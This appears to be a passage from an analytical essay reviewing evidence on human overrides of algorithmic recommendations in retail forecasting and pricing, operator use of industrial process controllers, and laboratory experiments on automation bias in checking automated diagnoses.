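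More recent work is less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, and large downward ones tended to help. The researchers found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and forecasters seemed instead to react to irrelevant or uninformative cues. A company therefore can't assume that an adjustment is based on relevant information, although planners may still know something useful.

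### When overrides help

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, Liang Xu's field experiment on store orders, found that managers overrode the system most when its recommendations were precise and following them was most valuable. They tended to comply when the system was least precise and their own judgment was worth most. Xu calls this the compliance trap and suggests that managers leave difficult decisions to the machine and trust themselves with easy ones. The published summary gives no effect sizes, so the trap could do a lot of harm or very little. If it is common, though, a company can't fix it by raising or lowering the override rate, because its managers are overriding the wrong recommendations.

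Balakrishnan and co-authors offer a possible explanation in laboratory work described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (*Management Science*). In three experiments on predicting demand, people tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own guess and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Suppose the software recommends 100, the manager thinks 140, and the manager always splits the difference. The resulting 120 is too low if demand will be 140 because of a festival missing from the software's data, and too high if the manager only has a hunch and the software is right. The manager gives the software too much weight in the first case and too little in the second. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could see whether their own information was new.

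How a person's knowledge enters the system may also matter. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran another large field experiment at a chain selling spare car parts. Merchants could change the demand forecasts that went into the software, instead of vetoing its decisions, and the algorithm then worked out the stock. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with using the software alone. The gains were greatest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. According to the paper's web appendix, the data cover 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and only 521 of the products were in the growth stage.

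The 5.77% loss and the 4.92% gain don't establish that people should correct a system's inputs and never its outputs, because the experiments involved different decisions as well as different ways of intervening. In the earlier one, buyers were saving products from removal, and reluctance to give up on a product would do more damage there than in a general forecast. The rule is still plausible, since a merchant may well know that a part is about to sell without being able to work out how many each of several hundred stores should hold.

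Other evidence also favours human judgment where the software has little relevant information. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found that a model usually set more profitable prices than salespeople in sales between companies, but that human judgment was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. In a field experiment on loan applications, also described in the *Management Science* introduction, human evaluators added more value when they used visible inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it. The inconsistencies gave them something specific to check, whereas many of the small forecast adjustments seem to have had no such basis.

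Local knowledge seems likely to help in staff scheduling. A manager may know, for example, that a new cashier is not ready for Saturday afternoon or that a delivery will arrive late. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) examines an AI staff scheduler. Kwon describes the research as examining how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding the scheduler. That supports the view that some overrides help, but it doesn't establish whether the average override does.

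An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency provides firmer evidence on how to assign work. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The experiment did not test overrides directly, because the algorithm replaced the managers entirely, and a better algorithm might have done better. But the result is a counterexample to the idea that human discretion always makes results worse.

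Overrides can also come too late. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned some customer-service workers on its Taobao shopping site to supervise an AI agent that handled routine chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that workers preserved service quality when they took over a chat because the agent couldn't solve the problem. When the software called them in after the customer had become frustrated, they did less well and put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. They limited the decline in quality better when they stepped in earlier on their own initiative. However, Alibaba randomized which workers had the agent, not when they intervened, so the chats they took over early may have been easier to rescue regardless of timing.

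### Would fewer overrides be better?

Making fewer overrides would probably improve average results for mature car parts and for forecasts that people would otherwise raise slightly. Reducing oversight as a whole is much harder to justify, because one of its purposes is to catch rare, expensive errors.

Imagine a warehouse whose staff override 1,000 orders a year at an average loss of €5 each, or €5,000 in total. Once every five years, on average, the software makes a mistake that would cost €100,000, and the staff always stop it. This saves an average of €20,000 a year, four times what the other overrides lose. If these mistakes occur independently and at a constant rate, a year-long experiment has an 82% chance of including none, and a 13-day experiment has a more than 99% chance. Researchers who saw none would correctly report that the overrides had lost money during the experiment.

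If staff catch only one in ten of these mistakes, the benefit falls to €2,000 a year and the overrides cost more than they save. Whether overrides are worthwhile therefore depends on how often staff catch serious errors, which none of the override experiments measured.

The overrides in these experiments were also poorly suited to catching many serious errors. Zalando's category managers could only lower a price, so they could not stop the algorithm from selling a coat far too cheaply. The car-parts buyers could keep a product that the tool would have removed, but the experiment did not test whether they would notice one that it wrongly kept. Both companies were testing commercial discretion over many fairly ordinary decisions. Zalando's algorithm also had limits on discounts and weekly price changes, which prevented some extreme errors before anyone saw the prices.

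The forecasting research has a different limitation. Before calculating the averages in the table, Fildes and colleagues excluded products with very low sales and cases where either forecast was zero, then trimmed the extreme values. This is sensible for measuring typical accuracy, because a few extreme percentages can distort an average. But a reviewer ought to catch a forecast of zero for a product that is still on sale. The final forecast was also wrong by more than 250% in 3.1% of adjusted cases, so human intervention can cause rare, large errors as well as prevent them.

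Short trials can also miss changes in how people use their discretion. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that gave local managers authority over prices. The managers began using it only after two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. A two-week trial would have recorded almost no effect.

Zalando's proposed filter could raise average profit while weakening oversight. It blocks an override when the company's software predicts that the override will do badly. Most of the overrides it blocks may well be mistakes. But if a manager is reacting to something the forecast has missed, such as a sudden change in fashion, the same faulty forecast may cause the filter to block the correction. The filter is therefore least reliable when the forecast is wrong, which is also when a manager's private information is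 most valuable.

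## How much do plant operators let automatic controllers do?

Zalando's managers and the car-parts buyers changed the software's decisions one product at a time. An operator in a refinery or chemical plant can switch the software off altogether, or leave it on but restrict it so tightly that it has almost no effect.

### The layers of control

Most automatic control in a plant happens in simple loops. Each loop measures one quantity with a sensor, such as the temperature of a tank, and adjusts a valve or heater to keep the reading at a target called the setpoint. Nearly all loops use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) method, which bases each correction on how far the reading is from the setpoint, how much error has built up over time and how fast the error is changing. Desborough and Miller say in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that a typical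 refinery, chemical plant or paper mill has between 500 and 5,000 such loops. Both worked for the control-systems supplier Honeywell, and their data go up to about the year 2000.

An operator can put a loop in manual, and the valve then stays where the operator sets it. Engineers call a loop closed when the reading feeds back to the valve and open when it does not.

Model predictive control sits above the simple loops and usually works by changing their setpoints. It might raise a temperature setpoint from 110 to 112 degrees and leave the loop to move the valve. Some sites add a real-time optimizer on top, which sends the predictive controller new targets every few hours, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008). (APC, or advanced process control, is the industry's term for predictive control and related methods.) Each layer depends on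 those beneath it, so one sticking valve can make a controller two levels up perform poorly.

Strand and Sagli (2003), in *MPC in Statoil*, set out the calculation that the Norwegian oil company's predictive controllers repeat, typically once a minute. In simplified form it is

minimise Σ a(y − y\*)² + Σ b(u − u\*)² + Σ c(Δu)²

subject to u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max, with similar limits on y and Δu

y stands for the readings that matter, such as the purity of a product, and u for the settings the controller may adjust, such as a temperature setpoint. Δu is the change in a setting from one step to the next, and the asterisks mark preferred values. The weights a, b and c set how heavily each kind of departure counts. A model of the plant predicts how y responds to u.

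Operators influence the controller mainly by setting its limits. Statoil's operators can change setpoints and limits and take individual variables out of the controller, but only engineers can retune it. When the controller cannot meet every requirement, it keeps the settings within their limits and relaxes lower-priority targets, which can include product quality. An operator who narrows a temperature range to get through a difficult night can therefore make the purity target unreachable without changing the target itself.

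Desborough and Miller write that operators make hundreds of interventions in a shift, including entering new setpoints, switching controllers to manual and changing a predictive controller's limits.

### Simple loops in manual

Honeywell collected data on 26,000 PID controllers over about two years and graded how well each one worked. Desborough and Miller report that 16% were excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. They classed the remaining 36% as open loop.

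The 36% includes any loop that was in manual, or whose output was saturated, for more than 30% of the sample, so it covers more than the loops that operators had switched off. A saturated output is stuck at a limit, as when a cooling valve is fully open and the tank is still too hot. The controller is on but can't open the valve any further. Some other loops were in manual because that is their normal state, such as a bypass-flow controller that the plant needs only during start-up. Elsewhere in the same paper, Desborough and Miller give the open-loop share as "almost thirty percent" and attribute all of it to operators, which doesn't fit their definition.

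The 30% threshold also doesn't show how long each loop was out of action. If the 36% were each out for just over 30% of the time and the rest never were, the loops worked about 89% of the time on average. If the 36% never worked and every other loop was out for just under 30% of the time, the average was about 45%.

Data from one plant owner suggest that many loops are in manual for reasons unrelated to how well they work. *A practical approach for large-scale controller performance assessment, diagnosis, and improvement* (Paulonis and Cox, 2003) describes a system that monitors more than 14,000 loops in 40 plants at Eastman Chemical. About 30% of the company's loops were in manual at any given time, which is close to Honeywell's figure, and the vast majority were there for such reasons. Some belonged to processes that weren't running, or that didn't need them in their current operating mode.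 Others were dummy controllers that only hold data, or were left over from before the process changed.

Paulonis and Cox warn that Eastman may not be typical, and they don't count the loops in each group. Their account still deserves more weight than a supplier's guess about why loops are in manual, because Eastman's engineers could find out what each loop was for.

Eastman's bigger problem seems to have been loops that performed poorly but stayed in automatic. Of about 9,000 loops the company graded in automatic, 31% were only fair and 10% were poor, often because of a faulty valve or other hardware. In one area with about 400 active loops, staff repaired or replaced hardware on about 40. Over the following year or so, substandard production caused by control problems fell by 53%.

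More recently, Nash (2020) reported that 14% of loops at 116 facilities spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and another 5% were occasionally outside it. Nash compares this with a 1993 claim that plants ran more than 30% of their loops by hand, and credits better control equipment for much of the improvement.

Some improvement is likely, but the comparison exaggerates it. The 1993 claim was one consultant's observation, as Nash acknowledges. Nash's figure counts loops outside their *normal* mode, so it should exclude a start-up controller that is supposed to be in manual. Nash's sample consists of customers of Nash's company, Control Station, which sells loop-monitoring software, and plants that pay to monitor their loops probably look after them better than average. One customer, the food company Cargill, keeps its controllers in normal mode more than 95% of the time at monitored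 plants, according to Rockwell Automation's *How Cargill Achieves Sustainable Process Optimization*.

Control Station has since analysed loops from nearly 200 facilities. *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line* (Rice, 2026) reports that many loops plant staff thought healthy were saturated, in the wrong mode or missing their targets. It gives no percentages, so the larger sample doesn't show whether the 14% has changed.

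### How long predictive controllers stay on

Predictive controllers are a better test of whether operators accept automation, because companies rarely buy them without intending to use them. Desborough and Miller estimate that as many as 30% were inoperative, and that operators had set the limits on a similar share so tightly that those controllers did almost nothing. If both estimates are right, up to 60% of predictive controllers were contributing little. Desborough and Miller cite no source for either figure, so both are best read as the impressions of two people who saw many plants.

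Published averages for uptime are more favourable. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, a 2006 article, reports an average of 86% from a survey by Shell and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. Both figures come from a 2002 trade article, so they are more than twenty years old. They are also ambiguous, since an average of 77% could mean that every controller was off for nearly a quarter of the time or that nearly a quarter of controllers were always off.

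Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) reports that plants switch off about 65% of advanced process control (APC) projects in the second and third years if nobody regularly maintains their models. It cites a private communication, a 2008 report from the consultancy ARC and a 2006 article in Oil & Gas Journal.

The 2006 article states that 25% of applications fail within months of starting up, and another 40% fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring. A further 25% have good support but no monitoring, and deliver reduced benefits. The last 10% have both and deliver increasing benefits. The article doesn't give a 65% figure, so the claim probably comes from adding the first two percentages.

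If so, the claim misstates its source. The first 25% fail within months, well before the second year. Because the four groups add up to 100%, the 65% is a share of all applications, including the well-supported ones. The article gives no evidence for the list, and its author, David Shook, was chief technical officer of Matrikon, a company that sold monitoring software.

The list also seems to conflict with the uptime averages in the same article. If 65% of controllers were off, average uptime couldn't exceed 35%. Both could be right if plants restarted many failed controllers, as Oil & Gas Journal says they sometimes do, or if the surveys left out controllers that plants had abandoned. Even so, the 65% should not be used as a measured failure rate.

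Statoil's experience shows that high uptime is achievable. Its 26 predictive controllers had average service factors of about 99%, and Strand and Sagli say 98–99% is normal with proper maintenance. They estimate that one engineer can maintain ten medium-sized controllers in about a fifth of a working year. By 2012 the company had about 90 applications of its software, according to Strand's lecture *MPC in Statoil*, which has the same title as Strand and Sagli's earlier paper.

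Statoil built the software itself, so its engineers had some reason to present it well, but they also had to work with it. The company kept its controllers small, with an average of about six settings and seven readings each. It also trained operators before and after installation, and preferred to have an experienced operator on the project full time. Any of these could explain the result, and so could the fact that 20 of the 26 controllers were on distillation columns.

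### Clamping

Suppose a controller is allowed to set a temperature between 100 and 120 degrees, and an operator narrows that range to 109–111. The controller is still on all day, so its uptime is 100%, but it has only a tenth of its original range.

Suppose also that the best setting that day is 118 degrees, that the operator would choose 110 by hand, and that each degree above 110 saves €100 a day.

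| What the operator does | Uptime | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the range at 100–120 | 100% | €800 |
| Narrows it to 109–111 | 100% | €100 |
| Fixes the temperature at 110 | 100% | €0 |
| Leaves the range at 100–120 but runs by hand for six hours | 75% | €600 |

A manager who looked only at uptime would complain about the last operator, even though that operator saves six times as much money as the one who narrowed the range. How much money is lost by narrowing the range also depends on where the best setting falls. On a day when the best setting is 110.5, clamping to 109–111 costs nothing.

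Clamping restricts the controller more when it affects several settings at once. Boder's *Switching off* gives the example of a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The operator has two main settings, the temperature at the top and the flow to the reboiler at the bottom. If the operator narrows each to a tenth of its range, the controller can reach only 1% of the original combinations. With three settings narrowed this way, it can reach only 0.1%.

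Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the industry, calls clamping the most common problem he has seen in multivariable controllers. At one refinery, operators had switched off the optimizer on a fluid catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Boder found that they had gradually clamped most of the limits on the controllers underneath the optimizer, which left it nothing to optimize. The operators apparently thought the software had stopped working.

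This can happen without anyone deciding to disable the controller. One operator might narrow a range during a disturbance, and the next shift might inherit the new limits without knowing the reason for them. Widening them carries some risk and has little obvious benefit for the operator. But a narrow range can also be sensible. For example, an operator may know that a pump is close to failing and can't handle a higher flow, even though no engineer has updated the controller's limits yet.

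Engineers have proposed measures that would reveal clamping. The 2008 Oil & Gas Journal article recommends "effective utilization", which measures how much freedom a controller has left to move its settings. For simple loops, Control Global's *New process metric points way through a haze of KPIs* (2025) describes a score that multiplies three percentages: time in normal mode, operation within the designed output range, and how well the reading stays near its target. A loop that scores 100%, 50% and 80% gets 40% overall, so a loop that is always in normal mode can still score low if its output is saturated. One of the article's authors works for Control Station, which sells software that calculates the score. The idea is still sound, but a single number doesn't show whether the operator, the valve or the weather pushed the loop to its limit.

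### Why operators switch controllers off

Operators are sometimes right to switch a controller off. A predictive controller makes money by pushing the plant towards its limits, so those limits have to be built into it. If engineers left one out, or a new one has appeared since they designed the controller, it may push the plant into a state the operator knows to avoid. Boder recommends that designers ask several shift operators how they run the unit by hand, which readings they monitor and what they do when one approaches a limit.

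A controller that worked well when it was installed can also perform worse later. Its model describes the plant as it behaved during testing, but heat exchangers get dirty and feed rates change. Business goals can change too, and Oil & Gas Journal gives the example of a plant that could once sell everything it made but later has to cut output. A controller tuned for maximum throughput may then perform badly at minimising cost, because the plant is running against different limits.

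The trouble may lie in the simple loops beneath the predictive controller. In 1998, a temperature began to oscillate in a hydrocracker, another unit that breaks down heavy oil, at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. The predictive controller often had no room left to adjust the process, and the optimizer that maximised feed could not run safely. According to Desborough and Miller, engineers found that four key PID loops were badly tuned. After they retuned the loops, updated a few of the predictive controller's models and adjusted some temperature limits, they could turn the optimizer back on, and throughput rose. Pressing the operators to keep the optimizer running would have been dangerous and would not have fixed the cause.

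AIChE's guide recommends that engineers looking for faulty loops start with those that are always in manual, since operators quickly lose patience with controllers that work badly. Eastman's experience suggests that many of these loops will be idle for reasons unrelated to any fault, but the list is still an easy place to start.

In other cases the controller is right and the operator can't tell. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, a 2015 paper by Forbes, Patwardhan and other engineers from Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia, gives an example from a paper machine. Steam pressures in two dryer sections control the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target, and one of the steam pressures reaches its limit. Two separate loops would bring the first reading back to target and leave the second off target. The predictive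 controller lets the first reading fall below its target so that the second can get closer to its target. An operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted.

Forbes and colleagues describe two ways operators can misuse an automatic controller. They may switch it off whenever its actions are confusing, perhaps for the rest of the shift, or they may hand over all responsibility to it and blame it for every problem. Both come from not understanding what the controller is doing, but the controller's uptime falls only in the first case.

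Engineers at Saudi Aramco, which had more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities, saw operators make clearly better use of the controllers where they attended basic training and communicated well with engineers. The engineers give no figures, and training may not be the cause, since well-run facilities may be better at both training and maintenance. Training is still a plausible explanation. Boder has met operators who were on leave during the training, or who had worked outdoors and were new to the control panel, and considers it reasonable for them to switch off a controller that nobody has explained to them.

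Large controllers are harder to troubleshoot. A 2008 Oil & Gas Journal article describes one for a crude-oil column with 40 settings and 94 readings, which allows up to 3,760 relationships between a setting and a reading. According to Boder, operators tend to switch off the whole controller when something goes wrong and don't always try to isolate the fault. Statoil's software lets engineers divide a controller into up to eight groups, so that a failed sensor can suspend one group while the others keep running. A single large controller can in principle find savings that several small ones would miss, but those savings are lost when operators switch it off.

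Many of these faults persist because plants lack the engineering time to fix them. Dhaliwal's *Making APC Work* reports that advanced controllers are often only 15–20% of a plant engineer's workload, which also includes alarms, loop tuning and general troubleshooting. Perry (2019), of the plant owner Chevron Phillips Chemical, writes in *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple* that controllers became more complex over several decades while experienced control engineers became scarcer.

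Some operators prefer to run the plant themselves. Boder compares them to drivers who dislike cruise control. Nash says operators tend to switch critical or dangerous loops to manual when these run near a limit, and often say they feel safer in control. This creates a lasting conflict with predictive control, because most of the profit from predictive control comes from operating near limits, where mistakes also have the worst consequences. Operators' caution can therefore be justified even when the controller would do better on average.

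Boder's list of reasons comes from experience and includes no counts. Plants are also more likely to call in a consultant when a controller is failing. The list is therefore good evidence that these things happen, but weak evidence about which happens most.

### Controllers that learn from plant data

Engineers usually build the model for predictive control by changing the plant's settings and recording what happens. These models are mostly linear, meaning that doubling a change doubles the predicted effect. Some refineries now use neural networks, which learn from years of operating records and can represent more complicated relationships. Developers can also train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulation, and uses a score to learn which work best.

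*Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (Legrande and McCloud, 2025) describes a neural-network system at Big West Oil's 36,000-barrel-a-day refinery in Utah. The system works in closed loop, so its output goes to the plant without an operator entering each change. The refinery first used it on the catalytic cracker, where limited capacity in a downstream column had been holding back production. Legrande works for Big West and McCloud for Imubit, which supplied the software.

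What operators can still change depends on where the AI software sits in the control system. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes AI optimization software that continually updates the plant's targets as market conditions change. The software can work with an existing predictive controller or do both jobs in one application. If it sits above a predictive controller, the operator's limits should still apply, so if the AI sets a target of 118 degrees and the operator has set a maximum of 111, the controller should aim for 111. In a combined application, operators can narrow a range or remove a variable only if the developers have provided a way to do it.

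The uptime figures above don't cover neural-network controllers, so they can't show whether operators leave them on more than older controllers. But the old reasons for switching controllers off still apply. PTQ warns that neural-network controllers also need monitoring, maintenance and a clear owner, and its *ERTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025) describes refiners' existing control and optimization tools as often underused, or turned off when they drift.

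Clamping may be an even bigger problem for a controller that learns from old records. Legrande and McCloud write that if setpoints have barely moved in a unit's records, the model won't learn the full range of relationships in the process. If operators have held a temperature between 109 and 111 degrees for ten years, the records contain no direct evidence of what happens at 118. The software may still recommend 118, but an operator would have good reason to refuse.

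AI tools for simple loops can leave the final decision to an engineer. Emerson's product sheet *Ovation AI Loop Performance Monitor Agent* describes decision support software that finds badly performing loops and proposes new tuning for engineers to review, along with the likely cause of the problem and any cautions. High uptime doesn't show that engineers are reviewing these proposals, because the loops will stay in automatic even if an engineer approves the proposals without reading them.

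## Do people who accept a recommendation check it first?

Company logs don't show what people look at before accepting a recommendation. In a simulation, researchers can record this and plant wrong recommendations. In experiments with a simulated control room, participants usually looked at most of the information they needed. Even so, between a fifth and three-quarters of those who had never seen the system give a wrong diagnosis followed its first wrong one. Some of them had just looked at readings that contradicted it.

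### Watching a system that usually works

The early experiments studied monitoring rather than approval. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people were worse at catching automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but this effect nearly disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, list this among several studies that found complacency particularly with highly and consistently reliable systems.

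Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A study participant who only has to watch the system is therefore a poor model of a store manager who approves orders between serving customers and taking deliveries. The review finds that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also finds automation bias in experts, and in both individuals and teams, and concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

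Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a later experiment in which forty undergraduates watched an automated system for failures while they managed fuel and did a tracking task by hand. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested a greater tendency to complacency did worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had only moved their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, their tracking should have been better, so they may just have been less attentive overall.

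Gawron also describes an experiment by Riley in which pilots could hand a task over to automation. When the automation began to fail, a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure period. This doesn't prove they failed to notice, because a pilot might see the automation making mistakes and still prefer it to doing the task by hand.

### What people look at before they accept a diagnosis

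Approving a recommendation differs from monitoring because the person has a specific claim to check. The most detailed experiments on this use AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until something breaks, such as a valve that sticks open. An alarm then goes off and a diagnostic aid names the fault. The participant can order the repair immediately or check the diagnosis first.

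Tank levels, flow rates and trend graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The software therefore records every reading a participant opens. Participants also have to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so they never give the diagnosis their full attention.

For each fault, the researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to confirm the diagnosis, usually two to four. Someone who opens three of four necessary readings has done 75% of the checking, whether or not the diagnosis is right.

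In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students on AutoCAMS and divided them into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. Of the other three, one had an aid that named the fault, one had an aid that also listed what to do about it, and one had an aid that did both and carried out the actions once the participant approved. They told everyone with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, over about two hours, and misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

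While the aid was right, participants opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share did not fall over the two hours. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. An observer who only counted clicks would have concluded that participants were checking less, when they had mostly learned which readings they could skip.

Checking fell slightly when it took more effort. Participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults that needed only two readings, but 91.1% for the hardest faults, where they also had to change something in the system and see how it responded. People whose aid carried out the repair skipped the most steps on these faults. They also ordered repairs sooner, after about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses.

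Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 participants without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. The aided participants could also still diagnose faults themselves. When they later worked without the aid, they were about as accurate as they had been before they had it, and faster.

Of the participants whose aid only named the fault, 43% followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 50% of those whose aid also listed actions and 36% of those whose aid carried them out. With 14 people in each group, these differences are too small to show that one kind of aid is safer than another. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and co-authors, which Manzey and colleagues describe, provides some evidence that people check more when an aid will act unless they veto it. But that aid always waited a fixed time for a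 veto, so participants could not finish sooner by checking less, as they could with an "approve" button.

Participants with an aid still did better overall. They diagnosed nearly all the other faults correctly, while people working alone got 91% right. If people always missed 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong about a fifth of the time before they did worse with it than without it (0.09 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.21). They would probably become suspicious well before that. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and the aid could still do more harm than good if the nineteenth fault destroyed the plant.

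### Looking without noticing

Only 7 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

Judging by the timing of their clicks, people who caught the error slowed down when they reached readings that didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these participants were still checking the readings but had stopped taking them in.

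The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 88 other engineering students, using the aid that carried out repairs. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, they stopped the simulation and asked which readings the participant had opened and what these had shown. Eleven people had accepted the diagnosis, six of them after an incomplete check. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it was actually much lower. Only one person knew the readings contradicted the aid, and that person could give no clear reason for accepting the diagnosis.

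Only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings, so the questions were probably not too hard. But someone who has just found a contradiction has good reason to remember it, and someone who has accepted a diagnosis may work out afterwards what the reading "must" have been. Only four people looked and could not report what they saw, which is too few to tell whether people failed to notice the readings or forgot them. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from a flight simulator, where pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

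An employer who recorded every reading that staff opened would learn more than from approvals alone. But in the first experiment, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis would have passed a check of those records. Recording the time spent on each reading would not have identified them in advance either, because while the aid was right, people who later missed the error spent as long on each reading as those who caught it.

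### What changes after people see a failure

Bahner and colleagues used AutoCAMS to test whether people check an aid more after experiencing its failures in training. They studied 24 engineering students but excluded one for not following the instructions. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers made sure those students knew it had missed them.

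In the test that followed, the aid signaled and correctly diagnosed the first nine faults but gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. The second group had also been opening more readings while the aid reported no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

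The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to respond. The untrained students had apparently learned as much from one real failure as they would have from the training.

But neither the training nor the two silent failures did much to stop participants from trusting the aid on the last fault of the test, when it detected the problem but gave the wrong diagnosis. Although participants had learned that the aid could miss a fault, 74% followed the wrong diagnosis, in almost equal proportions in the two groups.

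In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, the same laboratory instead exposed participants to false diagnoses in training. These participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to check only for the kind of failure they have experienced. For example, a store manager who has seen the ordering system propose far too much milk may start checking quantities but still not look for products missing from the order.

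Incomplete checking explains more of the errors in this experiment than in the one with 18 followers. On the nine faults before the first failure, participants opened about 60% of the relevant readings. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Unlike in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, how thoroughly people usually checked predicted who would catch the error. The 60% is not directly comparable with the 93.5% in that experiment, because the 93.5% counted only the readings necessary to settle the diagnosis.

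The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that seeing a wrong diagnosis helps people catch a later one. Half of the 88 students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session, and all of them saw one at the end.

| Experiment | What the aid had got wrong before | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed some faults, but never misdiagnosed one | 17 of 23 | 26% |
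| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Nothing | 18 of 42 | 57% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Nothing | 9 of 44 | 80% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | One diagnosis | 2 of 44 | 95% |

The detection rate for a first wrong diagnosis ranged from 26% to 80%, even though all the participants were engineering students using versions of the same simulator. Some of this variation is chance. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion who followed the wrong diagnosis (18 of 42) runs from about 29% to 58%. The experiments also differed in how long people practised and what the aid did, so there is no reason to treat any of these rates as the normal human detection rate.

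Participants who met the early failure trusted the aid much less afterwards. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid gave more correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high. In the longer sessions, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for people who had seen no failure. This gap of about five percentage points is much smaller than the difference in errors (5% versus 20%), which again suggests that how carefully people look at readings matters at least as much as how many they open.

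The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure did not significantly affect whether people followed the wrong diagnosis. Among people who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after twenty. If checking declined steadily with each success, more people should have followed it after twenty. But twenty successes is not many, and a difference of three people could easily be chance.

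These results conflict less than they appear to with the 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote both the review and the papers on all three experiments. Everyone in these experiments had instructions to check, and many still followed the first wrong diagnosis, which supports the review's conclusion about instructions. Experiencing a failure made errors less common but didn't eliminate them, and in Bahner's experiment it helped only with failures of the same kind. Employers therefore have good reason to include deliberate failures in training, though no experiment described here measured whether the benefit lasts even a week.

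### Checking a production schedule

A schedule is harder to check than a diagnosis because there may be no measurement that proves it wrong, only a better schedule that nobody has thought of. *Allocating functions to human and algorithm in scheduling* notes that research on dividing work between people and machines has focused on settings with time pressure and serious safety risks. Scheduling is often neither urgent nor dangerous, so results from spacecraft and cockpits may not apply to it.

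Cegarra and Hoc (2008), in *The role of algorithm and result comprehensibility of automated scheduling on complacency*, come closest to directly testing whether people check a recommendation before accepting it. They studied people who had to revise production schedules built by an algorithm, a role that factories often propose for human schedulers. They cite earlier research in which even experts who knew a machine's limits accepted its proposals without question.

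Cegarra and Hoc distinguish between understanding a schedule and understanding the algorithm that produced it. A schedule is comprehensible when what appears on the screen follows the conventions the scheduler expects. They found that schedulers needed a comprehensible schedule both to perform well and to limit complacency. Understanding the algorithm did not help in the same way, because it took so much effort that performance suffered.

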